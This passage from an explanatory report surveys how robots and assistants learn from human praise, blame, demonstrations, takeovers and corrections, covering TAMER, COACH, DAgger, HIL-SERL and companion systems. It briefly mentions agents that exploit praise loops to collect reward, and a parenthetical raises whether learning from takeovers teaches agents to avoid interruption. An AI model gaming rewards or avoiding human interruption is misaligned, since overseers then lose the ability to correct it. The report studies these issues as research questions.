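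That test was a little unfair, because those people had been training an agent that took only the next signal into account, and they might have acted differently with another. So Knox and Stone ran a new experiment in which people taught a simulated robot to find its way through a small maze, and they varied the discount factor between groups. Of the 42 resulting feedback models, 35 contained at least one loop with net positive reward. Trainers did try to adapt. At the highest discount factors, most of them gave more blame than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, half of the trainers who gave mostly blame left at least one such loop.

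An agent that looks only one signal ahead avoids the problem, but the trainer has to judge every kind of step because the agent learns what to do without learning the task's goal. For agents that look further ahead, Knox and Stone make the task seem endless by returning the agent to the start when it reaches the goal, so that it can receive more praise. In the example, walking to the door repeatedly brings +1 at every step, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, or about four times as much as shuffling.

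Knox and Stone tested this with VI-TAMER, which uses TAMER's model of the trainer's feedback to continually recalculate the long-run value of every square in the maze. In the endless version, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 succeeded about as often as those that looked only one step ahead, but the 0.99 agents had also learned something about the goal itself. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training, 9 of the 19 successful 0.99 agents found another way, while none of the successful agents with a factor below 0.9 did.

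The maze had only 30 squares, so the program could update all of them about forty times between moves. In a large task, a program has to concentrate its updates on situations close to the current one, and Knox and Stone found that this brings the difficulty back. The agent has already received praise in the places it knows, so it values them above the distant goal, which still has a value of zero. With these updates, the median agent took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone recommend that agents in current applications consider only the next signal, and they treat longer foresight as a research problem.

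### Praise for doing better than before

TAMER assumes that an action should get the same feedback whenever the agent takes it. But parents and animal trainers praise a clumsy first attempt and expect more later. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people treat software the same way.

In one experiment, people online were asked to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing some green ones. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from −50, for punishment, to 50, for praise and treats. The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. In the first two runs, one group saw it walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third and last run, every group saw it take the roundabout route.

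For the same first step of the last run, people gave an average score of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had already been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had been good. People whose dog had been bad differed significantly from each of the other two groups, a pattern that a fixed score for each action cannot produce.

MacGlashan and colleagues interpret such feedback as an estimate of what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

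A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, while V(s) is the long-run reward from following the current policy from the start. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a poor action leads to a reward of 0, a middling one to 5 and the best to 10. While the agent always takes the poor action, the middling one has an advantage of 5 − 0 = +5 and earns praise. Once the agent always takes the best action, the middling one has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5 and earns blame. The best action then has an advantage of 0, so the trainer can stop giving feedback without the agent losing what it has learned.

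The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that keeps to its usual route has an advantage of zero, and one that has got worse has a negative advantage. People punished both, and if anything were harsher on the dog that had not changed. They seem to have judged it against the best route as well as its own past. Trainers also do not always give less feedback as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which feedback tapered off, but Sophie's teachers gave more as they realised it was working.

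### How COACH changes the policy

If feedback already measures advantage, the agent has no need to model it. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses it to adjust the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, ∇π is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest, f is the feedback, and α sets the step size. Dividing by the probability keeps the policy from favoring common actions just because the trainer sees them more often.

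Suppose a robot can stay or move, with a 50% chance of each, and the policy has one adjustable preference score per action. With α set to 1, praise of +1 for staying raises its probability to 73%, and a second +1 raises it to 82%. If the first feedback for staying were −1 instead, the probability would fall to 27%. When the person gives no feedback, f is zero and the policy does not change. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates converge on a policy that no small change can improve.

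During live training, COACH assigns feedback to what the agent was doing a fixed time earlier, with gradually less effect on the actions before that. MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4. With +1 and −1, the effect dropped to about a fifth for actions one second further back. With +4, it had hardly faded even for actions ten seconds further back, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once.

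With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. To teach it to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that built on earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew exactly what sort of feedback COACH needs, so the trials don't show that an ordinary owner would get the same results.

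In one of these trials, praise made TAMER less likely to repeat the praised action. The trainer first taught the robot to stay when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses, and then to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When shown both, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer praised it once, it drove forward. If TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for moving, a single +1 is less than predicted, and with a step size of 0.5 the prediction for staying falls to 2.5, below the prediction for moving. Under COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action it refers to.

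Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar developed a different algorithm also called COACH, short for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. The trainer signals a direction, such as "more" or "less", "left" or "right". If a car steers too gently, the trainer presses "more", and the program takes a slightly sharper turn as its new target for that situation. This counts as correction in this report because the trainer indicates what the car should have done. The method suits actions that vary along a scale, and the trainer must know which way to adjust them.

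### Matching the method to the trainer

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared Q-learning, TAMER and their own COACH in a simulated grid, where the agent had to walk around a row of penalty squares. A program provided one of three kinds of feedback: points only for outcomes (+5 at the goal, −1 on a penalty square), those points plus 1 for every correct step, or the exact advantage of each action. The table combines their results with the failures described above.

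| Method | How it reads praise | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Points to collect over time | Points for outcomes only | Praise for single steps, which makes loops profitable |
| TAMER | The proper score for this action | A steady verdict on each step | Points for outcomes only, or praise that shrinks as the agent improves |
| VI-TAMER | Points to collect in a task that restarts | Small tasks in which it can update every situation | Large tasks, where it updates mainly what is nearby |
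| MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH | How far the action beats the agent's usual behaviour | Feedback on improvement, and steady verdicts too | Points for outcomes only, unless feedback reaches back to earlier actions |
| Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's COACH | It takes directions instead of praise | Steering, speed and other adjustable actions | A trainer who can judge the result but not say what to change |

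When the simulated trainer gave the exact advantage as feedback, COACH did best, as expected, because it was designed for this kind of feedback. TAMER never improved over 100 attempts in 29% of its runs, and Q-learning was still doing badly at the end of 14% of its runs. The simulated trainer could also read the agent's policy directly, while a person has to guess it by watching the agent. When the trainer judged each action the same way throughout, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

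The bias towards praise affects COACH too, though less severely. If a trainer adds the same bonus to every verdict in a given situation, the effect cancels out on average over many attempts. In a two-minute session it may not cancel out, because the agent strengthens whichever mediocre action it happened to try first. All the methods in the table also attach praise to something the agent has already done, even when the trainer meant it as advice about the next action.

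### From live trainers to language models

Paul Christiano and colleagues published a related method in the same year as Deep TAMER. Their agent also learned from a model of human judgment, but people compared pairs of short clips instead of scoring behaviour as it happened. Warnell and colleagues point out that this agent has to run through some 10 million steps in a simulator while the person is answering, whereas Deep TAMER needs a few thousand steps, runs on a laptop and could in principle train a robot that has no simulator.

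Developers of language models adopted comparisons and train their reward models on labellers' choices between two answers. Comparisons work well with a generous teacher, because someone who likes every answer still has to say which is better. They also remove the need to work out which moment a key press refers to. However, the teacher and learner no longer interact live.

Live evaluative feedback has since returned in programming assistants that train on users' replies. Pressing Tab to accept one of Cursor's suggestions works much like pressing the praise key. Like COACH, RLinf's guide does not use a reward model, but COACH ignores silence, while RLinf's ten-second rule counts it as blame. A programmer who stops to read a good suggestion carefully can therefore teach the system not to make it again.

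## Taking over from a robot and correcting its actions

A teacher who can both perform and judge a task can teach it more directly by demonstrating it than by giving praise and blame. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, records what the teacher saw and did, and trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each situation. The mail filter learns in much the same way, but a robot's mistakes also affect the situations it encounters next.

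### How small errors grow

If a car learns from a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane, the demonstrations don't show what the road looks like from the edge or how to steer back. When the car drifts slightly to the right, its next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and it may drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on the damage. Suppose a run has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a different action from the teacher's with probability ε. Compared with the teacher, the policy's extra cost over the whole run is at most

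εT², if ε is the error rate in situations the teacher visited

uεT, if ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself gets into

The recovery factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher does everything afterwards.

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the first bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. The total cost of 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway, so this bound guarantees nothing. The second bound is u × 0.01 × 100, which equals u. If the teacher could recover from any mistake with at most three bad steps, the extra cost is at most 3. If the robot is carrying an egg and can drop it on the first step, u may be close to 100, and the second bound is little better than the first.

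A robot's errors can add up quickly. Suppose a single mistake leaves the robot lost for the rest of the run. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, 63% of runs have gone wrong by step 100, and the average 100-step run contains 37 bad steps. A test on the teacher's recordings would still show an error rate of 1%.

### DAgger and its takeover variants

To get a low error rate in the situations that the policy gets into, the learner needs the teacher's answers for those situations. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects them like this:

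1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the program trains a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. The policy runs, and the program records the situations it gets into.
3. The teacher gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The program adds the answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and goes back to step 2.

In early rounds, the teacher can control some of the steps, because a poor policy gets into situations that a better one would never reach. At the end, the program keeps the policy that did best in validation. The number of rounds the guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to u × T. The guarantee also depends on how well any single policy of the chosen type could fit all the answers, so a model that is too simple keeps a high error rate even if the teacher continues for many more rounds. Ross and colleagues tested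 DAgger on steering in a racing game, where a person was the teacher, and on Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program. It outperformed earlier methods on both.

Step 3 is awkward for people because they have to say how they would steer a car that is not responding to them. In HG-DAgger, which Michael Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person instead watches the robot, takes over when it seems about to fail, and hands back control afterwards. The robot then learns by copying the person's actions.

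DAgger gets an answer for every recorded situation, including those the policy handled well, while HG-DAgger gets only continuous stretches of human control, which mostly begin near a failure. The second bound assumes a low error rate in every situation the policy reaches, so it doesn't automatically apply to a robot that has learned only from takeovers. Like a silent TAMER trainer, a person who doesn't step in may be satisfied or inattentive.

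### Learning from a push

A person standing beside a robot can correct it by pushing its arm. An ordinary controller resists the push or lets the arm give way, then returns to its original plan. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot's objective was wrong.

The robot scores each possible path by a few features, such as its length or its height above the table, and multiplies each by a weight. It plans the path with the lowest total cost. A push affects the arm at only one moment, so the program estimates the path the person wanted by bending the rest of the plan smoothly in the direction of the push. It then updates every weight:

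new weight = old weight − step size × (feature on the pushed path − feature on the planned path)

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee and cares only about the length of its path, with a weight of 1 on length and 0 on height. It plans a path 1 metre long with the cup 0.6 metres above the table. Its owner, worried about a spill, pushes the arm down. The pushed path is 1.1 metres long and has an average height of 0.3 metres. With a step size of 2, the new weights are

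height: 0 − 2 × (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.6

length: 1 − 2 × (1.1 − 1.0) = 0.8

The planned path now has a cost of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.16, and the lower path has a cost of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.06. The robot therefore keeps the cup low after the owner lets go and on later trips. If it had only copied the push, it would have learned one downward movement at one point on the table.

The weight on length also fell, although the owner had no complaint about length. In a 2018 paper, Bajcsy and colleagues dealt with this by changing the weight of only one feature per push. A missing feature is harder to deal with. If the owner pushed the robot to straighten a tilted cup, but the robot has no feature for tilt, it will interpret the push as a correction to height or length. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues addressed this problem by having the robot learn less from a push that its features could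 not explain well.

*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) lets the person supply the missing feature in words. The robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The person takes over, fixes the problem and describes the correction, for instance that a mug should stay upright as the robot sets it down. A second model turns this description into a short program with a condition for when the correction applies and a penalty for violating it. To pass a check against the recording, the program must give a higher penalty just before the takeover than during it. The main network is unchanged, but when the condition holds, it proposes several movements and the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted penalty.

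In a simulated task with a mug and a coffee machine, the method reached 84% success after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger reached 28% after at least as many. Copying helped mainly when the scene was the same as during the correction, and it did not work for new object positions. On three real tasks, Bahety and colleagues' robot made 61.0% of the possible progress on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The corrections have to be about where things are, so the robot could not learn to grip more gently this way.

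### Takeovers in reinforcement learning

A robot that only copies a person is limited by that person's speed and skill. Reinforcement learning can exceed those limits because it rewards the result, but a robot that starts by acting at random may never complete a task such as inserting a plug, leaving it with no reward to learn from. A person who takes over can guide it to the reward. Researchers have used takeovers to give the robot actions to copy, to signal that its preceding actions were bad, and to limit which actions it tries.

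Current work usually starts from HIL-SERL, the system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). A robot arm learns from camera images while a person watches and can take over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that moves the arm in any direction. Before training, the person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a classifier learns to recognise success from images. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Each training batch draws half its data from the demonstrations and half from the robot's live experience, and data from the person's takeovers goes into both collections.

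The robot does not copy these actions directly. It trains a value function, Q, towards

Q(situation, action) = reward + discount factor × Q(next situation, the policy's next action)

and adjusts the policy towards actions with a high value. Suppose a takeover ends in success and the discount factor is 0.99. The final action gets a value of 1, and an action ten steps earlier gets about 0.90, while actions in a failed attempt get 0. The robot now has something to aim for. It can also improve on what the person did, because a route that takes 50 steps to succeed has a value of about 0.61 at the start, and one that takes 25 steps has about 0.79.

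After one to two and a half hours of training, Luo and colleagues' robots succeeded almost every time on most tasks, including assembling a timing belt, plugging parts into a computer motherboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Compared with policies that copied the same amount of human data, the robots succeeded twice as often on average and worked 1.8 times as fast.

The cost is a person's continuous attention. When Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, ran HIL-SERL on five tasks, the person was in control for 34.3% of the steps. Often the robot was in no danger but was getting nowhere. UniIntervene hands much of this work to software, which estimates how close the robot is to success (V, from 0 to 1) and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short:

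risk = (1 − V) × sum over recent steps of (expected gain in V − actual gain)

with older steps counting for less. If the robot should gain 0.02 per step but has gained nothing for ten steps, the shortfall is 0.2 before discounting. That gives a risk of 0.14 when V is 0.3, but only 0.02 when V is 0.9 and the robot is nearly done. When the risk is high enough, the software searches its memory for a similar moment of trouble, finds a good position that the robot reached afterwards, and steers towards it.

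With this addition, the person's share of control fell to 14.6%. Deng and colleagues describe the drop as 57% fewer human interventions, although they measured steps under human control, not the number of takeovers. Average success rose from 81 to 88 in 100 test runs, with 20 runs per task, a difference that chance could easily produce. The drop in human control is the stronger result because it is much larger and averages three training runs. However, it doesn't count the human work in the past interventions that were recorded to build the software's memory.

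### Learning from what came before the takeover

A takeover also suggests that something had just gone wrong. RLIF, a 2024 method, uses the takeover itself as the training signal, so the robot learns to avoid actions that make people step in. (Whether this also teaches agents to avoid interruption as such is a separate safety question.)

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, applies the idea to a humanoid robot with fingered hands. Taking over such a robot is clumsy. A supervisor pauses it, an operator in a motion-capture suit tries to match its pose, and the supervisor then switches control. Even skilled operators hesitate at first or pull the hand back. The method therefore divides each run into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment period, and the recovery. It subtracts 1 point for each step and 500 points for a failure or for the end of the adjustment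 period.

If the recovery takes 100 steps, its first moment is worth about −100, while everything before it is worth −600 or less. The robot therefore learns that the recovery was good and that both its own attempt and the operator's fumbling were bad. The program also gives more weight to outcomes that beat its prediction. If half the runs from some position end at −100 and half at −600, an ordinary average is −350. Weighting the better outcomes nine times as heavily gives −150, which is closer to what the robot could achieve if it followed the better examples. The program then marks the 30% of actions that bring the most improvement as good and trains the policy on all the actions with their marks. When the robot is in use, the program steers the policy towards actions like those marked good.

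Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for wiping marks off a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster. Placing the 500-point penalty at the start of the takeover, so that the fumbling counted as recovery, lowered whiteboard success from 65% to 50% in an otherwise identical version. The difference is only three runs out of twenty, but it fits the explanation.

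Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, try to prevent the bad action altogether. Their system, PHIL, shows the operator the robot's next 30 steps (a second and a half) as coloured lines in a mixed-reality headset. This is a modern version of Thomaz and Breazeal's advice that a learner should show its teacher what it is about to do. If the lines head the wrong way, the operator squeezes a trigger and steers. The policy goes on making plans that the robot does not carry out. Each of these is a rejected plan, which the program pairs with what the robot actually did from the same position. Training then minimises

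−log σ(β × (error in predicting the rejected plan − error in predicting the correction))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the comparison counts. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.69 if the policy finds both equally likely, and drops to 0.13 if its error on the rejected plan is higher by 2.

After five correction runs per condition, PHIL averaged 70.3% success with one type of policy and 76.9% with another. HG-DAgger averaged 44.0% and 57.8%. That comparison changes both the timing of the corrections and the training method, so Jiang and colleagues also separated the two on four tasks with very few demonstrations. Averaging their results over the tasks gives:

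| How the operator decided to correct | Copying the corrections (HG-DAgger) | Preferring corrections to rejected plans (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|
| By watching the robot | 37% | 31% |
| By previewing its plan | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

The preview helped little when the robot simply copied, and comparing plans helped only when all the corrections came from previews. Simple copying with mixed data did about as well as PHIL. A few late corrections may teach the robot how to recover, while early ones show it how to do the task cleanly. The drop to 12% suggests that PHIL's training method is fragile, since an operator who sometimes reacts late would produce the same mix of early and late corrections. Policies trained on corrections from previews made roughly a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong.

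### Corrections as a limit on the search

The robot in Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, neither copies a correction nor scores it. It uses corrections to decide how far it may stray from what a person would do. The starting point is a vision-language-action model that stays fixed and proposes each movement. When the operator overrides a proposal, the system stores both the proposal and the correction, and a second network learns to predict the average correction and how much corrections vary for each part of the movement. Reinforcement learning then looks for better actions while trying to satisfy

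average over all parts of (action − predicted correction)² ÷ variance ≤ 0.3

Suppose a movement involves two joints, and people's corrections have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. An action that differs from the predicted correction by 0.1 in the first joint scores (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, which is over the limit. One that differs by 0.2 in the second scores (0 + 0.44) ÷ 2 = 0.22, which is allowed. The more people's corrections vary for a joint, the more the robot can experiment with it. When Zhao and colleagues measured real corrections on seven joints of an arm, the most variable joint had about three times the spread of the most consistent one. Training penalises actions that exceed the limit but does not rule them out.

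The tasks were plugging in a phone charger, hanging up a bag of snacks, aligning a cloth with a frame and, in simulation, placing a bowl. BEE averaged 91.2% success across the four tasks. RLT, which also learns from human corrections, averaged 57.5%, and DSRL, which takes no human input during its search, averaged 42.1%. The fixed model alone averaged 38.8%. The comparison with RLT is more informative because both methods received corrections, but it depends on the amount of data. With about three times as much data, RLT reached 96.7% on the phone charger. BEE's clearest gain was on the snack bag, where it reached 85%, compared with 21.7% for RLT and 0% for the fixed model.

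### Updating the robot during the session

Most of these systems collect corrections first and train later, or train only a small network on top of a fixed one. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a system that updates nearly all of a three-billion-parameter model while the robot is working. TIDE uses ordinary supervised learning, without a reward or value function. It discards any stretch of 50 actions that includes both the person's and the robot's, labels each remaining stretch by who was acting, and trains on the stretches with their labels. When the robot runs alone, TIDE has the model produce the kind of action a person would take. The robot gets a new version of the model after every five successful runs.

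In a session on inserting a screwdriver bit, the person controlled only 3.7% of 38,839 time steps, but the robot's own actions were also useful for training. The final policy, trained on both with labels, made 80% of the possible progress, compared with 67.5% when training used only the person's actions from the session and 65% when it used both without labels. TIDE keeps only successful runs, so the robot's actions in the data come from attempts that succeeded, sometimes after the person took over.

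Each session took less than an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Across four tasks, TIDE beat both the starting policy and a policy trained on the same amount of extra demonstrations. But a robot that kept its old policy during the session and trained afterwards did nearly as well. TIDE completed no more test runs than this robot on one task, one more out of 20 on two others, and two more on the last. The reasoning behind DAgger suggests that corrections to the newest version should be more valuable, but over a single hour any such advantage was too small to measure. TIDE does let the person see improvements and respond to them in the same session.

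### Is the person's action the right answer?

DAgger's theory measures the learner against the teacher, so it treats whatever the teacher does as correct. Zhao and colleagues found that copying corrections lowered success on the phone charger task from 90% to 63.3%. In the *ROVE* experiments, HG-DAgger performed worse than the starting policy on both tasks, and its robot often hesitated like its operators. But Jiang and colleagues found that in their harder task, putting a lemon in a drawer, HG-DAgger raised a pretrained model's success from 0% to 68% with ten demonstrations and to 80% with thirty.

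These findings are compatible. A person's corrections can only slightly improve a policy that already succeeds nine times in ten, and inconsistent corrections can make it much worse. Almost any competent example helps a policy that always fails. A handheld controller and a simple gripper also let people make cleaner movements than a full-body suit does. Jiang and colleagues kept the original demonstrations in the training data, which helps prevent the robot from losing skills it had already learned.

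Sometimes more than one action is right. If a person steers left around a bottle on one occasion and right on another, a robot that learns the average of the two drives into the bottle. BEE represents corrections by one average and one spread, so it would loosen its limit when the spread is wide but still centre that limit on the bottle.

A successful run can also contain poor examples. In *RoboPrompt*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) let people correct a robot by drawing a line or a target on its camera image, which requires far less skill than moving an arm remotely. They found wobbling, repeated opening and closing of the gripper, and long detours in some successful runs, so they kept only those that resembled expert demonstrations and did not take much longer. After two or three rounds, the average number of interventions on three tasks fell from 2.86 to 1.60. Treating the person's action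 as noisy evidence seems the safer default, especially for complicated robots and for policies that already work well.

The experiments behind all this are small:

| System | Real-robot tasks | Test runs behind each success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TIDE (Gu and colleagues) | 4 | 20 |
| BEE (Zhao and colleagues) | 3, plus 1 in simulation | 60 |
| ROVE (*ROVE*) | 2 | 20 or 30 |
| UniIntervene (Deng and colleagues) | 5 | 20 |
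| PHIL (Jiang and colleagues) | 4 | 25 |

A robot that succeeds in 16 of 20 runs has a measured success rate of 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Large jumps such as BEE's on the snack bag are well beyond this margin of error, but a difference of one or two runs is very weak evidence that one method is better. More test runs would not show how much a result depends on one lucky training session. That requires repeating the training, which Gu and colleagues did not do.

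Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. HIL-SERL succeeded almost every time in its developers' tests and 81% of the time in Deng and colleagues' tests. It never succeeded on the two tasks in Zhao and colleagues' tests, even though the operator was in control for over 90% of the training. Those tasks took up to a minute, and training included only tens of practice runs, which is too few for a policy that starts from scratch.

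The largest gap in the evidence is how much the results depend on the operator. *ROVE* lists differences in operator skill as one cause of poor takeovers, and Zhao and colleagues leave work with several operators to future research. BEE's measure of which joints people correct consistently may therefore partly reflect the habits of whoever operated the robot.

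## Companion systems and assistants that keep a record of their user

The robots in the last section kept most of what they learned in the weights of a neural network, where people can't read it. A system can instead write down what it has learned about a person and consult those notes before it acts. Researchers have built these records from planning models, logical facts and, in language-model assistants, plain sentences. They have found it much easier to get a system to record a correction than to apply it at the right moment.

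### Six characteristics and a profile

Biundo and Wendemuth worked in a research centre, based in Ulm and Magdeburg, that wanted to give ordinary devices six characteristics: competence, individuality, adaptability, availability, cooperativeness and trustworthiness. Four components have to produce them together:

- Perception uses cameras, microphones and other sensors to work out what is going on and how the user feels.
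- The knowledge base holds the user model, a description of the subject area and a list of possible actions. It also tracks the current state of the user and the surroundings.
- The planner works backwards from the user's goal. It picks an action that achieves the goal, then actions that make the first one possible, until it reaches the present situation.
- The dialogue component chooses between speech, text and other ways of communicating, and explains the plan if the user asks.

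Explanations are supposed to support a companion system's competence and trustworthiness. Communicating in the way the user prefers supports its individuality and adaptability, and responding quickly supports its availability and cooperativeness. Biundo and Wendemuth cite a brain-imaging study in which an unexpected half-second delay in feedback affected brain activity as strongly as no feedback at all.

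A specialist writes the first version of the knowledge base. The user model covers technical knowledge, preferences, abilities, personality, motivation and typical emotional patterns, and the system helps to keep it up to date. Suppose the profile of someone who does woodwork at home says "beginner":

1. The planner reads this and splits "pre-drill the board" into several small steps.
2. The user skips the explanations and starts drilling. The system logs the reaction.
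3. The same thing happens in several more projects.
4. The system changes the entry to "experienced with drilling", and from then on the planner gives one instruction instead of several.

Waiting for repeated evidence prevents a user's brief impatience from changing the profile, but it also slows learning. Suppose a beginner skips an explanation 30% of the time and an expert 90% of the time. A system that updates after one skip would mistake three in ten beginners for experts in the first project. Requiring five skips in a row would reduce that error to about one in 400 beginners over the first five projects, but the system would also fail to recognise four in ten experts. Biundo and Wendemuth specify only that the behaviour must differ from the profile "for quite a number of episodes". They present the update as a design and report no test of it with users.

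### Changing the plan during a project

Behnke, Bercher and colleagues (2020), in *New Developments for ROBERT*, tested a more modest kind of adaptation. ROBERT is an app that guides beginners through do-it-yourself projects, which the researchers developed with the toolmaker Bosch. Its planner looks for the shortest plan, so it usually recommends a hand saw, because an electric saw needs setting up first. A user who would rather have the electric saw can tell ROBERT so. ROBERT translates the request into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, never or at some point in a sequence:

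never (hand saw) and at some point (electric saw)

The planner then looks for a plan that completes the project and satisfies the formula. ROBERT adds each new request to the earlier ones. If no plan can satisfy them all, it drops requests, starting with the oldest, until a plan can satisfy the rest.

A user's newest request is a reasonable guide to what they want now, but their oldest may matter more. For example, a user might rule out the electric saw because it frightens them, and later the hand saw because of a sore wrist. The project still requires sawing, so ROBERT drops the first request and recommends the electric saw, even though the user was afraid of it.

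In the study, 32 beginners each built a key rack. Behnke and colleagues asked them in advance which saw they preferred, then secretly made ROBERT start with the other one. Two people ignored the instructions and used their preferred saw anyway, and one was given the preferred saw from the start by mistake. Of the other 29, 19 switched to their preferred saw. On average, participants rated the importance of being able to adjust the instructions at 4.24 out of 5. They rated ROBERT 3.17 out of 5 overall, down from 3.89 for an earlier version, possibly because it had started with the wrong saw. Half the participants used a version that also offered help unasked, using a drill that sensed what they were doing, but they rated ROBERT no higher than the others did.

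Participants switched saws by pressing a button, so the study did not test how well ROBERT understands wishes in ordinary language. It also covered only one project, which is too short to test a profile that changes over time. However, the ten people who did not switch show how such a profile could be wrong. A system that learned only from their behaviour would record them as preferring a saw they had not chosen when asked, although the question forced them to choose and some may hardly have cared.

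### Companions that learn by analogy

Ken Forbus's group at Northwestern University uses the name "Companion" for a different kind of system. *Companion Cognitive Systems* (Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs, 2008) describes the group's effort to build software that learns like an apprentice, by working with people and remembering examples. The software relies on three operations. Matching lines up two situations and carries facts from one to the other, as when someone who has started one car with a key assumes that another car needs one too. Retrieval finds a stored example that resembles the current problem. Generalisation merges similar examples and records how often each fact held, though the group was only beginning to add this operation to Companions in 2008.

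The organisation that runs the Advanced Placement physics exams for American high-school students tested a Companion on exam-style problems. The Companion started with basic algebra and no physics equations, and took every equation it used from worked solutions to earlier problems. These solutions improved its initial performance by an average of 63.8% across six ways of varying the problems. The researchers traced most failures to errors in how people had encoded the problems and to some physics-specific strategies. After they fixed these and repeated the test themselves, the improvement was 98.5%. Learning by analogy takes few examples, but it depends heavily on people encoding them correctly in logic.

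A Companion also runs an information kiosk in the reception area of Northwestern University's computer science department. According to the university's *Companion-based Information Kiosk*, the kiosk has operated almost continuously since September 2018, apart from a break during the pandemic. Its training set has about 11 questions and answers for each type of question, and training from scratch takes five minutes on a tablet.

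The kiosk does not recognise returning visitors. Its online successor, SocialBot, runs on Microsoft Teams, where users log in, so it can remember what they like to eat and drink, which computer science topics interest them, and whether it may share this with others. Nakos and Forbus (2025), in *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture*, explain how such a system can withdraw what it has learned. The system tags each fact with its source and a time, and when it withdraws a source, it deletes the facts that no other source supports.

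Suppose SocialBot reads on the department's website that talks A and B are this week, and a user mentions talk B in conversation. The next night, the website lists only talk C. SocialBot withdraws its earlier reading of the page and drops talk A. It keeps talk B because the conversation still supports it, even if the organisers have cancelled the talk. The tags show where a mistaken belief came from, but the system must also judge which source to trust. Nakos and Forbus leave that to future work.

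The long-term goal for Companions is knowledge autonomy, meaning that a Companion acquires and organises its own knowledge, but this is still some way off. In one experiment, a Companion extracted 976 everyday facts from 2,679 Simple English Wikipedia articles with a precision of 71.4%, so about 280 of them were wrong. Most of what Companions have learned in such experiments never became a lasting part of their shared knowledge base.

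### Teaching a rule in words

Most of the learners described so far tried to improve at a fixed task. In interactive task learning, the person also teaches the task itself, including its goal and the permitted actions. *Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017) compares this with teaching someone a board game, where the learner needs the rules before any strategy is useful. Its leading example is Rosie, a robotic agent that has learned 17 simple games and puzzles, including Tic-Tac-Toe.

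They also describe a mobile robot that Rehj Cantrell and colleagues could teach an action by specifying three things:

- Condition: you are at a closed door.
- Action: you push it one metre.
- Result: you will be in the room.

A planner like the one in the Ulm design can use this rule backwards. To collect a parcel from an office, the robot first has to be in the office. That matches the rule's result, so the planner makes the rule's condition its next goal. The robot drives to the door, pushes it and goes in.

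One instruction applies to every closed door, including doors that open towards the robot. The teacher can correct this by adding "that opens away from you" to the condition, without changing the robot's other rules. The correction only helps if the robot can detect which way a door opens, just as the coffee-carrying robot needed a feature for tilt before it could learn about tilt. Laird and colleagues add that Cantrell's robot could learn individual actions this way, but not entirely new goals to pursue on its own.

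In 2017 they did not expect deep learning to be the core method for this kind of teaching, because a teacher has limited patience and each instruction has to take effect at once. Language models have since made this much easier, because their long training on text happens beforehand and they can then follow a new written rule immediately. It is still difficult to get them to follow the same rule a week later.

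### Corrections stored as text

A language model's reply depends on its weights and on its prompt, the text it receives:

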